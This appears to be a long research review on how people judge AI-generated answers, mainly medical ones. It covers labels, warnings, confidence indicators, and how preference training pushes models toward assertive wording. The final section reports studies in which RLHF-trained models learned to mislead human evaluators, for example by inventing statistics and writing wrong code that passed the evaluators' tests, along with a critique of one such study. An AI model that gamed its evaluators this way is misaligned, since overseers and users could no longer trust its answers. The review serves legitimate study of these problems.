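Physicians who didn't know the source rated the AI answers about as accurate as the doctors' answers, with no significant difference. Physicians who did know rated the AI answers more than a point lower. With three raters, Shekar and colleagues set the cutoff for low accuracy at 6 points. Given the average and spread of the blind ratings, at most 17% of the AI answers can have scored that low, whereas the original panel classed 44% as low accuracy.

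Shekar and colleagues interpret the gap as bias against AI among physicians. The two groups were different people, but they scored the doctors' answers similarly, so one group was probably not just stricter than the other. Another possible explanation is that knowing the source made the first group check more carefully, while the blind group let errors pass because the text read well. The study can't show which explanation is right, because nobody compared the answers with medical guidelines or another outside standard.

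If bias is the explanation, many of the 30 "low-accuracy" answers were acceptable, and the laypeople who accepted them were not overtrusting them. If careful checking is the explanation, polished writing can mislead physicians too, which would be more worrying than the result in the title.

### Whether readers noticed any difference

Readers judged 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. The difference is not significant (*p* = 0.12 after correction for three comparisons, about 0.06 without it). But judging from the published statistics, the true gap could plausibly be anything from about zero to 17 percentage points.

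The same applies to trust. The gap between high- and low-accuracy answers could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.45 points. The upper end is larger than the significant gap of 0.41 points between high-accuracy AI answers and doctors' answers.

In the third experiment, averaged over the three labels, participants judged 95% of high-accuracy AI answers valid, 88% of low-accuracy ones and 83% of doctors' answers. The second experiment had produced nearly the same figures with a different group of people reading answers from the same pool, so readers probably do distinguish the two kinds of AI answer, but only slightly.

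Even this small gap is hard to interpret. GPT-3 wrote only one answer to each question, so the high- and low-accuracy answers were about different questions, and the low-accuracy ones may have come from harder questions. "Valid" is also vague. Some readers may have taken "Is this a valid response?" to mean "Does this answer the question?", which a false answer can do.

The participants were not ill, and most were under 50. Someone with a real symptom knows more about it than a one-line question contains, and may notice when an answer doesn't fit. But they may also want a reassuring answer to be true. The experiment can't show which matters more.

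### Polish more than assertiveness

To check whether the writing itself explained the ratings, Shekar and colleagues compared the answers' length, emotional tone and readability. They found no significant differences and concluded that they had controlled for language. The AI answers averaged 40 to 44 words and the doctors' answers 47, so length can't explain the AI answers' advantage, as it may for chatbots that write several paragraphs.

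The readability index (Flesch Reading Ease) is less useful, because it counts only the words in each sentence and the syllables in each word. It can't detect misspellings, missing words or jumbled sentences, which were common in the doctors' posts. One doctor, explaining how a football player should tape his fingers, wrote "circulaiton" and "iif" and left a bracket unclosed. Another began by copying out most of the patient's question. The AI answers to the same questions were clean, grammatical prose. Readers' ratings of how well they understood the answers reflect this. High-accuracy AI answers scored 0.61 higher than doctors' answers, the largest gap in the experiment. Easier reading may have raised judged accuracy, as it does with trivia statements, or it may just have let readers find out what the answer was.

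The doctors' answers were also probably not their best work. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* notes that doctors tend to contribute to such forums voluntarily and probably aimed to be useful rather than thorough.

The study provides much less evidence about assertiveness. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor wrote "No" and explained that the usual treatment is a drain, while GPT-3 wrote that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. When asked about marijuana and heart medication, GPT-3 began by saying there was no definitive answer. The physicians' blind ratings of strength, 7.65 for AI answers and 7.73 for doctors' answers, also suggest that GPT-3 was no more assertive than the doctors. If the style of the AI answers won readers over, it was probably because the writing was polished.

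If so, the AI advantage should shrink when the human writers take more care. *Rethinking Pediatric Asthma Education Through Large Language Model Generation and Simplification* tested something close to this. In a randomized, double-blind study, health professionals and children's caregivers rated AI-written asthma material against an established text by experts. The AI text scored slightly higher, but no difference was significant after correction. As with the GPT-3 answers, this doesn't show that the two texts are equal.

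In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators, graded beginner, advanced and expert, compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 real questions about drug treatment. They preferred the physicians' answers in 97% to 100% of cases. The beginner found factual errors in 46% of ChatGPT's answers and 6% of the physicians'. The expert found them in 56% and 17%, respectively. Both also rated the physicians' language higher. However, the evaluators often disagreed about which answers contained errors, and the beginner was probably not a layperson.

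In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both general users and therapists rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama above those of licensed therapists on every dimension. Participants who correctly identified the AI-written answers still rated them higher. The ratings covered qualities such as clarity, encouragement and respect, so they show how much people liked the answers, not whether they believed them.

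### Conversations about a medical problem

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations about symptoms, rather than ratings of finished paragraphs, in a randomized experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read a medical scenario, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache, chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

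Bean and colleagues had some participants discuss a scenario with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. They collected 600 responses per group in 2024 and also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
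| Named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right action when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model listed a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, about half as often as the models had mentioned one to them. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of roughly 47% if the model users' rate was about a third. Participants chose the right action about 43% of the time with or without a model, and all groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

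Information was lost both from participants to models and from models to participants. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. In an extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in nearly the same words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

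Participants were also poor at choosing among a model's suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. They could also list their own ideas, but someone who had copied the model's suggestions at random would have done almost as well. Readers in the GPT-3 study and in the exam and trivia experiments of Steyvers and colleagues were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

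However, participants dropped many correct suggestions, so the results do not support the claim that people accept whatever a chatbot tells them. Bean and colleagues did not vary the style of the answers, so they can't show how much tone mattered. When asked to justify a choice, one participant did say that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back information and used it later to test the model's suggestions, which is about as close as a layperson can get to testing a medical answer the way a programmer tests code by running it.

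All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but doubt that this will automatically help users. ChatGPT Health, a more recent OpenAI product, still makes serious mistakes about urgency, which is what a patient deciding whether to go to hospital most needs to know. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 test in which it underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated that of 64.8% of cases that needed only care at home.

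Medical training only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions alone and then with a model's advice. When their own answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept their answer 92% of the time if none of the model's citations seemed to support its advice, but only 35% of the time if one did. When they were wrong and the model was right, they were also more likely to accept its advice with a supporting citation (77%) than without one (34%). The experimenters did not assign support at random, so wrong advice with a supporting citation may have been more plausible to begin with. But laypeople are probably no better than physicians at judging whether a medical source supports a claim.

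### Patients say they are cautious

The public appears less trusting in surveys than in the experiments. *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* found that 39.1% of 115 respondents considered AI health information less trustworthy than traditional sources, while 6.1% considered it more trustworthy. In *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, a survey at one ear, nose and throat clinic, patients rated the models' answers significantly higher for comprehensibility (median 5) than for medical accuracy (median 4). These patients did not treat clear writing as proof of accuracy, at least when asked about the two separately.

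Survey respondents and experiment participants answered different questions. A person can distrust AI in general and still find a particular paragraph convincing, especially if they don't know AI wrote it. Similarly, the students in Sah and colleagues' experiments gave an untested adviser modest credibility ratings but then followed the advice closely. Some patients also name style as a reason for trust. Respondents quoted in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) valued AI's clear explanations and said its objective tone increased their trust.

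*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* reports that disagreements between AI and physicians were uncommon and rarely led patients to side with the AI. Most patients asked for clarification, reinterpreted the AI's answer in light of the doctor's explanation, or saw another doctor. But doctors can correct an AI's answer only if they hear about it, and in the rare-disease survey, 78.3% of respondents had never discussed AI-generated information with a health professional.

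## What changes when readers are told about the source or its reliability

Patients and other readers might judge AI answers better if a notice told them about the source or its reliability. Publishers can label a text as AI-written, chatbot companies can warn users that AI makes mistakes, and an interface can show the model's confidence in each answer. A notice may make readers trust all AI answers less, or it may help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

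A notice that is identical on every answer can improve calibration but does little for discrimination. Suppose a warning led Ana, from the invented example of ten answers, to take 30 points off every estimate. Her average estimate would be right, but her ranking of the answers would stay the same, and so would her AUC. To raise her AUC, a notice has to differ between right and wrong answers or get her to check them.

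Chatbot users already know that AI wrote every answer, so labeling each one as AI-written adds little information. Such labels matter more for news, social media posts and health pages, where readers might otherwise assume that a person wrote the text.

### Headlines labelled as AI-generated

In the first experiment of *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), 1,976 Americans each saw 16 news headlines, half true and half false. Half were the original headlines, and ChatGPT had written the other half from the full articles. Some participants rated how accurate each headline was, from 1 ("certainly false") to 6 ("certainly true"), and others rated how likely they were to share it. The table shows the accuracy ratings, with the last two gaps calculated from the reported effects.

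| Notice | Change for true headlines | Change for false headlines | Gap between true and false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.32 |
| "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on all AI-written headlines | about −0.2 | about −0.2 | about 1.3 |
| "False" on all false headlines | not significant | −0.58 | about 1.9 |

The AI label lowered trust in true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it didn't help readers tell them apart. It couldn't have, because half of the AI-written headlines were true, the same share as among the human-written ones. The "false" label widened the gap in trust between true and false headlines, but only because fact-checkers had already identified the false ones, which nobody can do for every answer a chatbot writes.

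The 0.21-point drop in judged accuracy is about 4% of the scale, and willingness to share the headlines did not fall significantly. In a Pew Research survey, 56% of Americans said they would feel less confident about a news article if they knew AI had written it. The small drop in judged accuracy and the survey result can both be true if many people lower their ratings a little.

Altay and Gilardi also tested whether labelling only some AI-written headlines leads readers to take a missing label as a sign of reliability. They found no such effect, and no change in people's trust in the news generally.

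In an earlier American study, *News from generative artificial intelligence is believed less* (2022), Longoni and colleagues labelled the same human-written headlines as the work of either a person or AI. Altay and Gilardi report that the AI label lowered judged accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when participants saw only one kind of label, and by 3.6 points when they saw both. In that study too, the label lowered judged accuracy for true and false headlines alike.

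### Accuracy, credibility and persuasion

A reader can doubt the facts in a text and still be persuaded by its argument, or believe the facts and think less of the author. Three larger experiments differed in which of these responses they measured.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, had a random sample of 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. This sample represents the public better than the volunteer panels in most of this research. Half of the participants read a version that ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

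Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, before and after reading a message in favour of it. GPT-4o wrote every message. Each participant was told that the author was an expert AI model, that the author was a human policy expert, or nothing about the author.

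In two studies, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same answers to four medical questions, on subjects such as giving up smoking and acid reflux. The answers were attributed to a physician, an AI chatbot, or a physician working with AI. The table gives results from the second study, with 1,230 people in the UK.

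| Study | AI label compared with | Judged accuracy or reliability | Persuasion or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No label | −0.16 on a 5-point scale | Support for the policy: −0.02 on a 5-point scale (not significant) |
| Gallegos and colleagues | No label | Not significant | Support for the policy: +0.1 on a 100-point scale (not significant) |
| Gallegos and colleagues | "Human policy expert" | Not significant | Support for the policy: −1.0 on a 100-point scale (not significant) |
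| Reis and colleagues | "Physician" | Lower (*d* of at least 0.21) | Willingness to follow the advice: lower (*d* of at least 0.31) |

The British result on policy support is weak evidence about persuasion. All participants read the article, and nobody measured their views beforehand, so the article may not have persuaded anyone even without a label. The American messages did persuade people, raising support by an average of 9.7 points. Judging from the confidence interval, the AI label could plausibly have reduced that gain by at most about 1.7 points, or a little under a fifth, compared with no label. Most participants noticed and believed the label, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

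It is less clear why the label lowered judged accuracy in Britain but not in America. Gallegos and colleagues called the model an "expert", which may have offset any doubts the label raised, and they had corrected the factual errors in its messages. They also had only about 530 people per label. If accuracy ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, a study of that size would fail to detect a drop as large as the British one about a quarter of the time.

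Reis and colleagues found that people rated advice from "a physician with AI" about as unreliable as advice from AI alone, so involving a physician didn't remove the penalty. The label made no difference to how easy they found the advice to understand. It reduced their stated willingness to follow the advice but not their curiosity about its source. When participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly given the advice, 18.5% did so for the chatbot and 19.3% for the physician.

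A physician had checked all the medical advice, so this experiment can't test whether readers can tell good advice from bad. If anything, readers who rated the advice lower because of the label became less accurate. The smaller label experiment on GPT-3's medical answers had too few readers per label to determine whether labels help people identify poor advice.

Altay and Gilardi describe a study by Toff and Simon in which an AI label made news articles seem less trustworthy but not less accurate or less fair. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites a study by Böhm and colleagues in which readers thought an AI author less competent but rated its advice just as highly. It also cites a study by Teigen and colleagues in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named AI as the author. Gallegos and colleagues measured resistance to an argument,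 which is different from judging it unpersuasive.

Disclosing AI use can also lower trust in the person who discloses it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that in 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, disclosure reduced trust because it made the work seem less legitimate, whether or not people already suspected AI. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, attribute what appear to be the same 13 experiments to Schilke and Reimann and note that the lost trust was in people and organisations. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated physicians as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if they used AI, even if only for administration. These results are weak evidence about whether readers believe a given sentence, and summaries that cite them as evidence on judged accuracy go beyond what the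 experiments measured.

### Why the penalty varies

Part of the variation comes from what people take "AI-generated" to mean. In a second experiment, Altay and Gilardi gave about 3,000 people in the US and UK different definitions of the label. Some participants read that AI had only improved the style of a journalist's article, some that it had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, and others that it had chosen the topic and written everything. The label significantly lowered ratings only in the last group and among people who received no definition. Without an explanation, readers seem to assume that nobody supervised the AI. If a newspaper uses the same label for an article that AI has only proofread, readers will rate it lower because they assume AI wrote it unsupervised.

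The effect of an AI label also depends on what it is compared with. Reis and colleagues compared AI with a physician, whom most people trust highly, whereas Wang and colleagues compared it with an unlabelled article that some readers may already have suspected of being AI-written. Among the American participants who saw no label, 31% thought AI had written the message and 39% thought a person had. When many readers already believe that AI wrote a text, adding a label would have less effect.

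The penalty may also be larger when labels contrast, as seems to have happened in the study by Longoni and colleagues. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research in which people distrusted AI-written text mainly when they believed some of the content came from AI and some from people.

Familiarity is a more speculative explanation. Wang and colleagues showed half of their participants a short note about generative AI before the article. The note made the label less damaging, although they had expected the opposite. Their figures imply that the label lowered judged accuracy by about 0.24 points without the note and 0.08 with it. They suggest that the note made AI-written news seem normal. If so, the penalty may have shrunk since the experiment in mid-2024, when about half of the participants who answered a question about generative AI had heard little or nothing about it.

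But *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) still found a source effect. In July 2025, the study showed 1,502 US adults health advice attributed to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, and people found the human nurse's advice the most credible. The study also varied whether the advice matched common expectations. For lowering cholesterol, one intuitive answer recommended cutting saturated fat, while the accurate but counterintuitive answer recommended cutting carbohydrates and still eating full-fat dairy. Intuitive advice seemed more credible, and this mattered about as much as the source, sometimes more. Readers therefore rely on their own sense of what sounds right as well as the label, and that sense can mislead them whoever wrote the advice.

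No recent meta-analysis seems to have settled how large the average effect of AI labels is. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* cites a meta-analysis of short automated news reports that found relatively small differences in how people perceived them. But that research mostly covered reports such as weather forecasts and earthquake notices, which software produces by filling numbers into a template, so it is a poor guide to how people react to a chatbot's prose.

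### Whether a label cancels the effect of polish

If polished writing makes AI text seem more accurate than it is, disclosure might correct the error. Readers might lower their estimates by a similar amount, which would add a negative constant for labelled text to the formula for judged accuracy. Or they might stop using polish as a cue, which would reduce *b*.

Altay and Gilardi's first experiment comes close to testing whether an AI label makes readers less impressed by ChatGPT's writing, because it varied the label and the writer independently. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human-written originals. Labelling ChatGPT's headlines as AI lowered their ratings by 0.21 points, to about the level of unlabelled human headlines. But human headlines wrongly labelled as AI lost about as much, so there was no sign that the label reduced the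 advantage of ChatGPT's writing. The headlines may also have differed in more than polish, since ChatGPT could have picked different facts from the article.

Akpinar and colleagues used a similar design with longer texts. They showed 69 readers with machine learning expertise three abstracts of the same research paper: the original, one written by a small Llama model that had the full paper, and the original after the same model had edited it. They told half of the readers how each abstract had been written and had the other half guess. Readers rated the edited abstracts highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the fully generated ones lowest.

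Readers couldn't reliably tell which abstracts involved AI, though they were confident that they could. Their beliefs about authorship affected their ratings, though a reader who dislikes an abstract may also conclude that AI wrote it. Only the disclosed labels were randomly assigned. With about 35 readers in each half, the study could reliably detect only a large effect of disclosure, roughly 0.7 standard deviations if each reader had given one rating. The ratings covered trust and several aspects of quality, so they don't show whether disclosure helped anyone find an error.

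Akpinar and colleagues cite two other studies with similar results. In one, people preferred AI-written answers when they didn't know the source, but the preference fell when they did. In the other, disclosure reduced the advantage that AI-written advertisements had in quality ratings. Wang and colleagues varied style differently, making the article either enthusiastic ("UBI: A Brighter Future for All in the UK") or balanced. The label lowered judged accuracy about equally for both, although the articles also differed in their arguments.

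Nobody seems to have directly tested whether an AI label changes how much polish raises accuracy ratings. Such an experiment would need polished and clumsy versions of answers that make the same claims, some of them wrong, with and without the label. If polish raised ratings by 0.3 standard deviations and the label halved that effect, detecting the change with 80% probability would take about 5,600 readers giving one rating each. The experiment would need fewer readers if each rated many answers.

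### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. This duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it.

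Under this rule, publishers can leave AI-written text unlabelled once an editor has approved it. A labelled news article will therefore often be one that no editor reviewed, so readers who take the label to mean full automation will often be right. But a missing label is only weak evidence that a human wrote the article.

Four Chinese government bodies issued labelling rules for AI-generated content in March 2025. In the United States, members of Congress proposed similar rules in two 2023 bills, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, but neither became law.

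American newspapers rarely disclose AI use voluntarily. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that an automated detector classed 9.1% of recent articles as wholly or partly AI-generated, though this is an estimate because detectors make mistakes. Of the articles the researchers checked by hand for disclosure, only 4% acknowledged help from AI.

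Article 50 concerns who or what produced a text and doesn't require a statement of how often the system is wrong. Companies add such statements voluntarily, usually as one line below the chat window.

### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning works better than that standard disclaimer. They assigned 500 US adults to five groups, all of which used the same simulated chatbot. The baseline group saw only the disclaimer. The other four first read a series of cards, each of which described a risk, showed an example conversation and explained what was wrong with the reply. The cards covered either general or health-related risks, and some groups also read why language models have these faults. All participants then saw five health conversations with real ChatGPT replies and rated their trust in AI for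 health information.

People who had read cards had an average trust of 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 in the baseline group, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, but explaining the causes made no significant difference.

Readers of the cards were no more confident than the baseline group about deciding when to rely on AI (3.85 compared with 3.97). Many participants wrote that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would check or how. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer chatbots to a search engine for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship, where they still preferred chatbots.

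The warning may have improved calibration among the people who needed it most. In the baseline group, participants who scored lowest on a two-question quiz about language models trusted them most, and the cards brought low scorers' trust closer to that of higher scorers. But the experiment measured trust in AI generally, not in particular answers, and didn't ask participants to tell right answers from wrong ones, so it can't show whether the new level of trust was more accurate.

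Ordinary users would probably react less than the participants, who had to spend at least five seconds on each card and rate its importance, and who answered the trust questions minutes later. Because they had just read a list of failures, some participants may also have guessed what the experimenters hoped to find. The comparison doesn't show what the usual disclaimer achieves, because every group saw it. In research on repeated statements, general warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference.

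### Showing how confident the model is

A confidence indicator that varies from answer to answer could help readers tell right answers from wrong ones if it is accurate and they use it. The experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers use such indicators. Its participants were 5,151 Americans who used AI at least monthly. Each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, right or wrong, about a physics problem, the dose of a blood pressure drug or caring for a snake plant. Most answers came with an indicator of high or low confidence, shown as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about whether sources agreed. The rest came with only source icons or with nothing.

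The experimenters assigned the indicator without regard to whether the answer was right. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, average judged accuracy on a five-point scale was:

| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.77 |
| Incorrect answers | 3.62 |
| High-confidence indicator | 3.77 |
| Low-confidence indicator | 3.62 |

Readers barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, even though the wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and a physics calculation that multiplied instead of dividing. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen right answer would be rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 55% of the time. An indicator unrelated to correctness affected ratings as much as correctness did, with *a* and *b* in the formula both about 0.15.

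The two effects added together, with no sign that the indicator worked differently on right and wrong answers. A wrong answer marked "high confidence" would therefore get about the same rating (3.69) as a right answer marked "low confidence" (3.70). Even an indicator that was always accurate would help only a little. It would double the gap between right and wrong answers to about 0.3 points, and readers would rate the right answer higher about 59% of the time.

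This probably understates what a reliable indicator could achieve over time. Participants saw only one answer, so they could not learn whether the indicator was worth using. Players in the Marvin trivia game got feedback and nearly always decided correctly when the wording was accurate. A real indicator would be less accurate than the perfect one or Marvin, because models are often confident in wrong answers.

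After Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. Overall, it fell further for people who had seen high-confidence indicators. Like the confident witnesses who turned out to be mistaken, a chatbot loses credibility when its indicator overstates confidence and people learn that the answer was wrong.

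Indicators can also make readers more skeptical of answers without making them better at telling which are correct. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

People may also misunderstand what the numbers mean. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was right or that came from its source. One user assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Another said he would use the indicator to decide how much research to do himself. If a wrong answer were labeled "high confidence", the first user wouldn't check it, and the second would need to know how often such labels are wrong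 to have a reason to check it.

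## How raters' taste for assertive answers passes into trained models

Language models learn part of how they write from people's ratings, before readers see any labels or confidence indicators. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. If raters miss errors in assertive answers, their choices can favour those answers, the reward model can learn that preference, and training can pass it on to the language model.

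### From choices to rewards

Reward models of the kind that *RewardUQ* (2026) describes use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two answers' rewards into the probability that people prefer one to the other. Solved for the gap, the formula shows what the model learns when a share *p* of raters choose answer X over answer Y:

*r*<sub>X</sub> − *r*<sub>Y</sub> = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

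If raters choose X 75% of the time, the gap settles near ln 3, or about 1.1.

Suppose that raters notice 9% of the errors in assertive wrong answers and 57% of those in hedged ones. These figures come from the experiment by Hosking and colleagues and only roughly approximate true detection rates, but they are good enough for an illustration. Suppose also that raters never find fault with a correct answer, reject an answer when they notice an error in it, and choose at random between two answers when they notice no error in either.

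| Answer | How often raters choose it over a correct answer | Reward compared with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 0 |
| Wrong, assertive | 45.5% | −0.18 |
| Wrong, hedged | 21.5% | −1.30 |

A wrong answer scores about 1.1 points higher if it sounds sure, while replacing an assertive wrong answer with a correct one adds only 0.18. In this example, the whole gain from assertiveness comes from errors that raters miss, not from a liking for assertiveness itself. With the less extreme detection rates that individual raters may have had, 19% and 55%, the gain from sounding sure would be about 0.85 and the gain from being correct 0.38.

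Sounding sure raises an answer's rating only when the answer is wrong. A model with a 90% chance of being right therefore gains about 0.1 points on average by sounding sure, and one with a 20% chance gains about 0.9. The incentive to stop hedging is strongest on the questions the model is least likely to get right, where readers most need hedging.

Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point. With the standard penalty, set at strength β, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(reward gap / β). If a model starts by wording half of its wrong answers assertively, the assertive share rises to 75% when β is 1, which roughly matches the raters' own preference, and to 99% when β is 0.25. A weak penalty can thus turn a three-to-one preference among raters into something the model does nearly every time. *How RLHF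 Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) covers a related fault, agreeing too readily with the user, and gives conditions that connect preference data with a bias in the reward and a later drift in behaviour.

Training on these rewards also favours correct answers, though only a sixth as strongly in the example, and only if the model can produce them. When it doesn't know the answer, it can raise its reward only by changing its wording.

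### What preference data and reward models penalise

Zhou and colleagues looked for the bias in four datasets that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had used to train a reward model. Phrases of certainty appeared in 2.72% of the texts that people chose and 2.95% of those they rejected. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, people chose plain text 9% more often than text with a phrase of certainty, and they chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. These raters mildly disliked hedges but did not favor phrases like "I'm certain", so "a taste for assertive answers" describes them only loosely.

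The reward model's bias against hedges was much stronger. Zhou and colleagues had it score only the opening words of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, phrases of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. By the formula above, the gap between plain openings and hedges implies that people would prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time, but the choices in the training data were close to even. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because the reward model was trained on whole answers but here scored fragments such as "I think it's".

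They also compared versions of the same models before and after RLHF, a better-matched test than comparing Llama 2 with Command. When prompted to express confidence, the earlier versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than phrases of certainty, and the RLHF versions did the reverse. One of the earlier GPT-3 versions had been trained to follow instructions but had not gone through RLHF, which suggests that the ratings stage caused the shift. But the comparison doesn't control for accuracy, and a more accurate model should hedge less.

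Newer reward models still penalise hedges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one that led RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers to questions with known solutions. All five models preferred a wrong answer without this hedge to the same answer with it, whereas a sensible reward model would prefer the hedged version. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer carried the hedge.

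Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can overshoot. On school maths problems, OpenAssistant's older reward model did no better than chance at choosing between a correct solution of about 170 words and a wrong one of similar length. It picked the correct solution much more often when that solution ran to about 480 words. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes favoured a short wrong solution over a long correct one.

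Fein and colleagues did not train any language models on these rewards, so their tests can't show how much of the bias a chatbot would learn.

### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested that last step in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small language models with RLHF and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

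For the story questions, they tried two reward models. One was trained to imitate people's judgments of such arguments, and the other was a general model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of chatbot replies. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, which was close to how their evaluators checked code.

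The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per story question, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes per program. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
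| Story questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Actual accuracy barely changed. With the general reward it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result. Together, the figures for that setting imply that evaluators approved about as many correct answers per hundred as before, and about nine more wrong ones. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged more than half of the answers.

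Evaluators used the full three minutes on the story questions before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so less effort can't explain the decline in their accuracy. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the training, so the decline didn't come from a few gullible people either.

After training, the story model invented statistics that seemed relevant and argued consistently for one option, whereas before it had sometimes started with one option and ended with the other. The trained programming model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, yet they often passed every test the evaluators wrote, so readability can't explain why evaluators approved them. Wen and colleagues didn't measure how assertive the answers sounded, so their results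 apply to convincing answers in general, not specifically to assertive ones.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the training setup was unrealistic. The original code cut each story, typically about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), to fewer than 500. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received none of the story. Neither model had the information to identify the right answer, so training could reward only a plausible argument. When they reran the original code, the language model learned to pick the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

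They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let it reason step by step before answering. With these changes, RLHF with a general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but went back to using the cut stories, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

The critics tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. The original study's first author told them that withholding the story was deliberate, since human judges in earlier research had not read the whole story either. But the original paper doesn't mention this choice, and those earlier judges had other aids.

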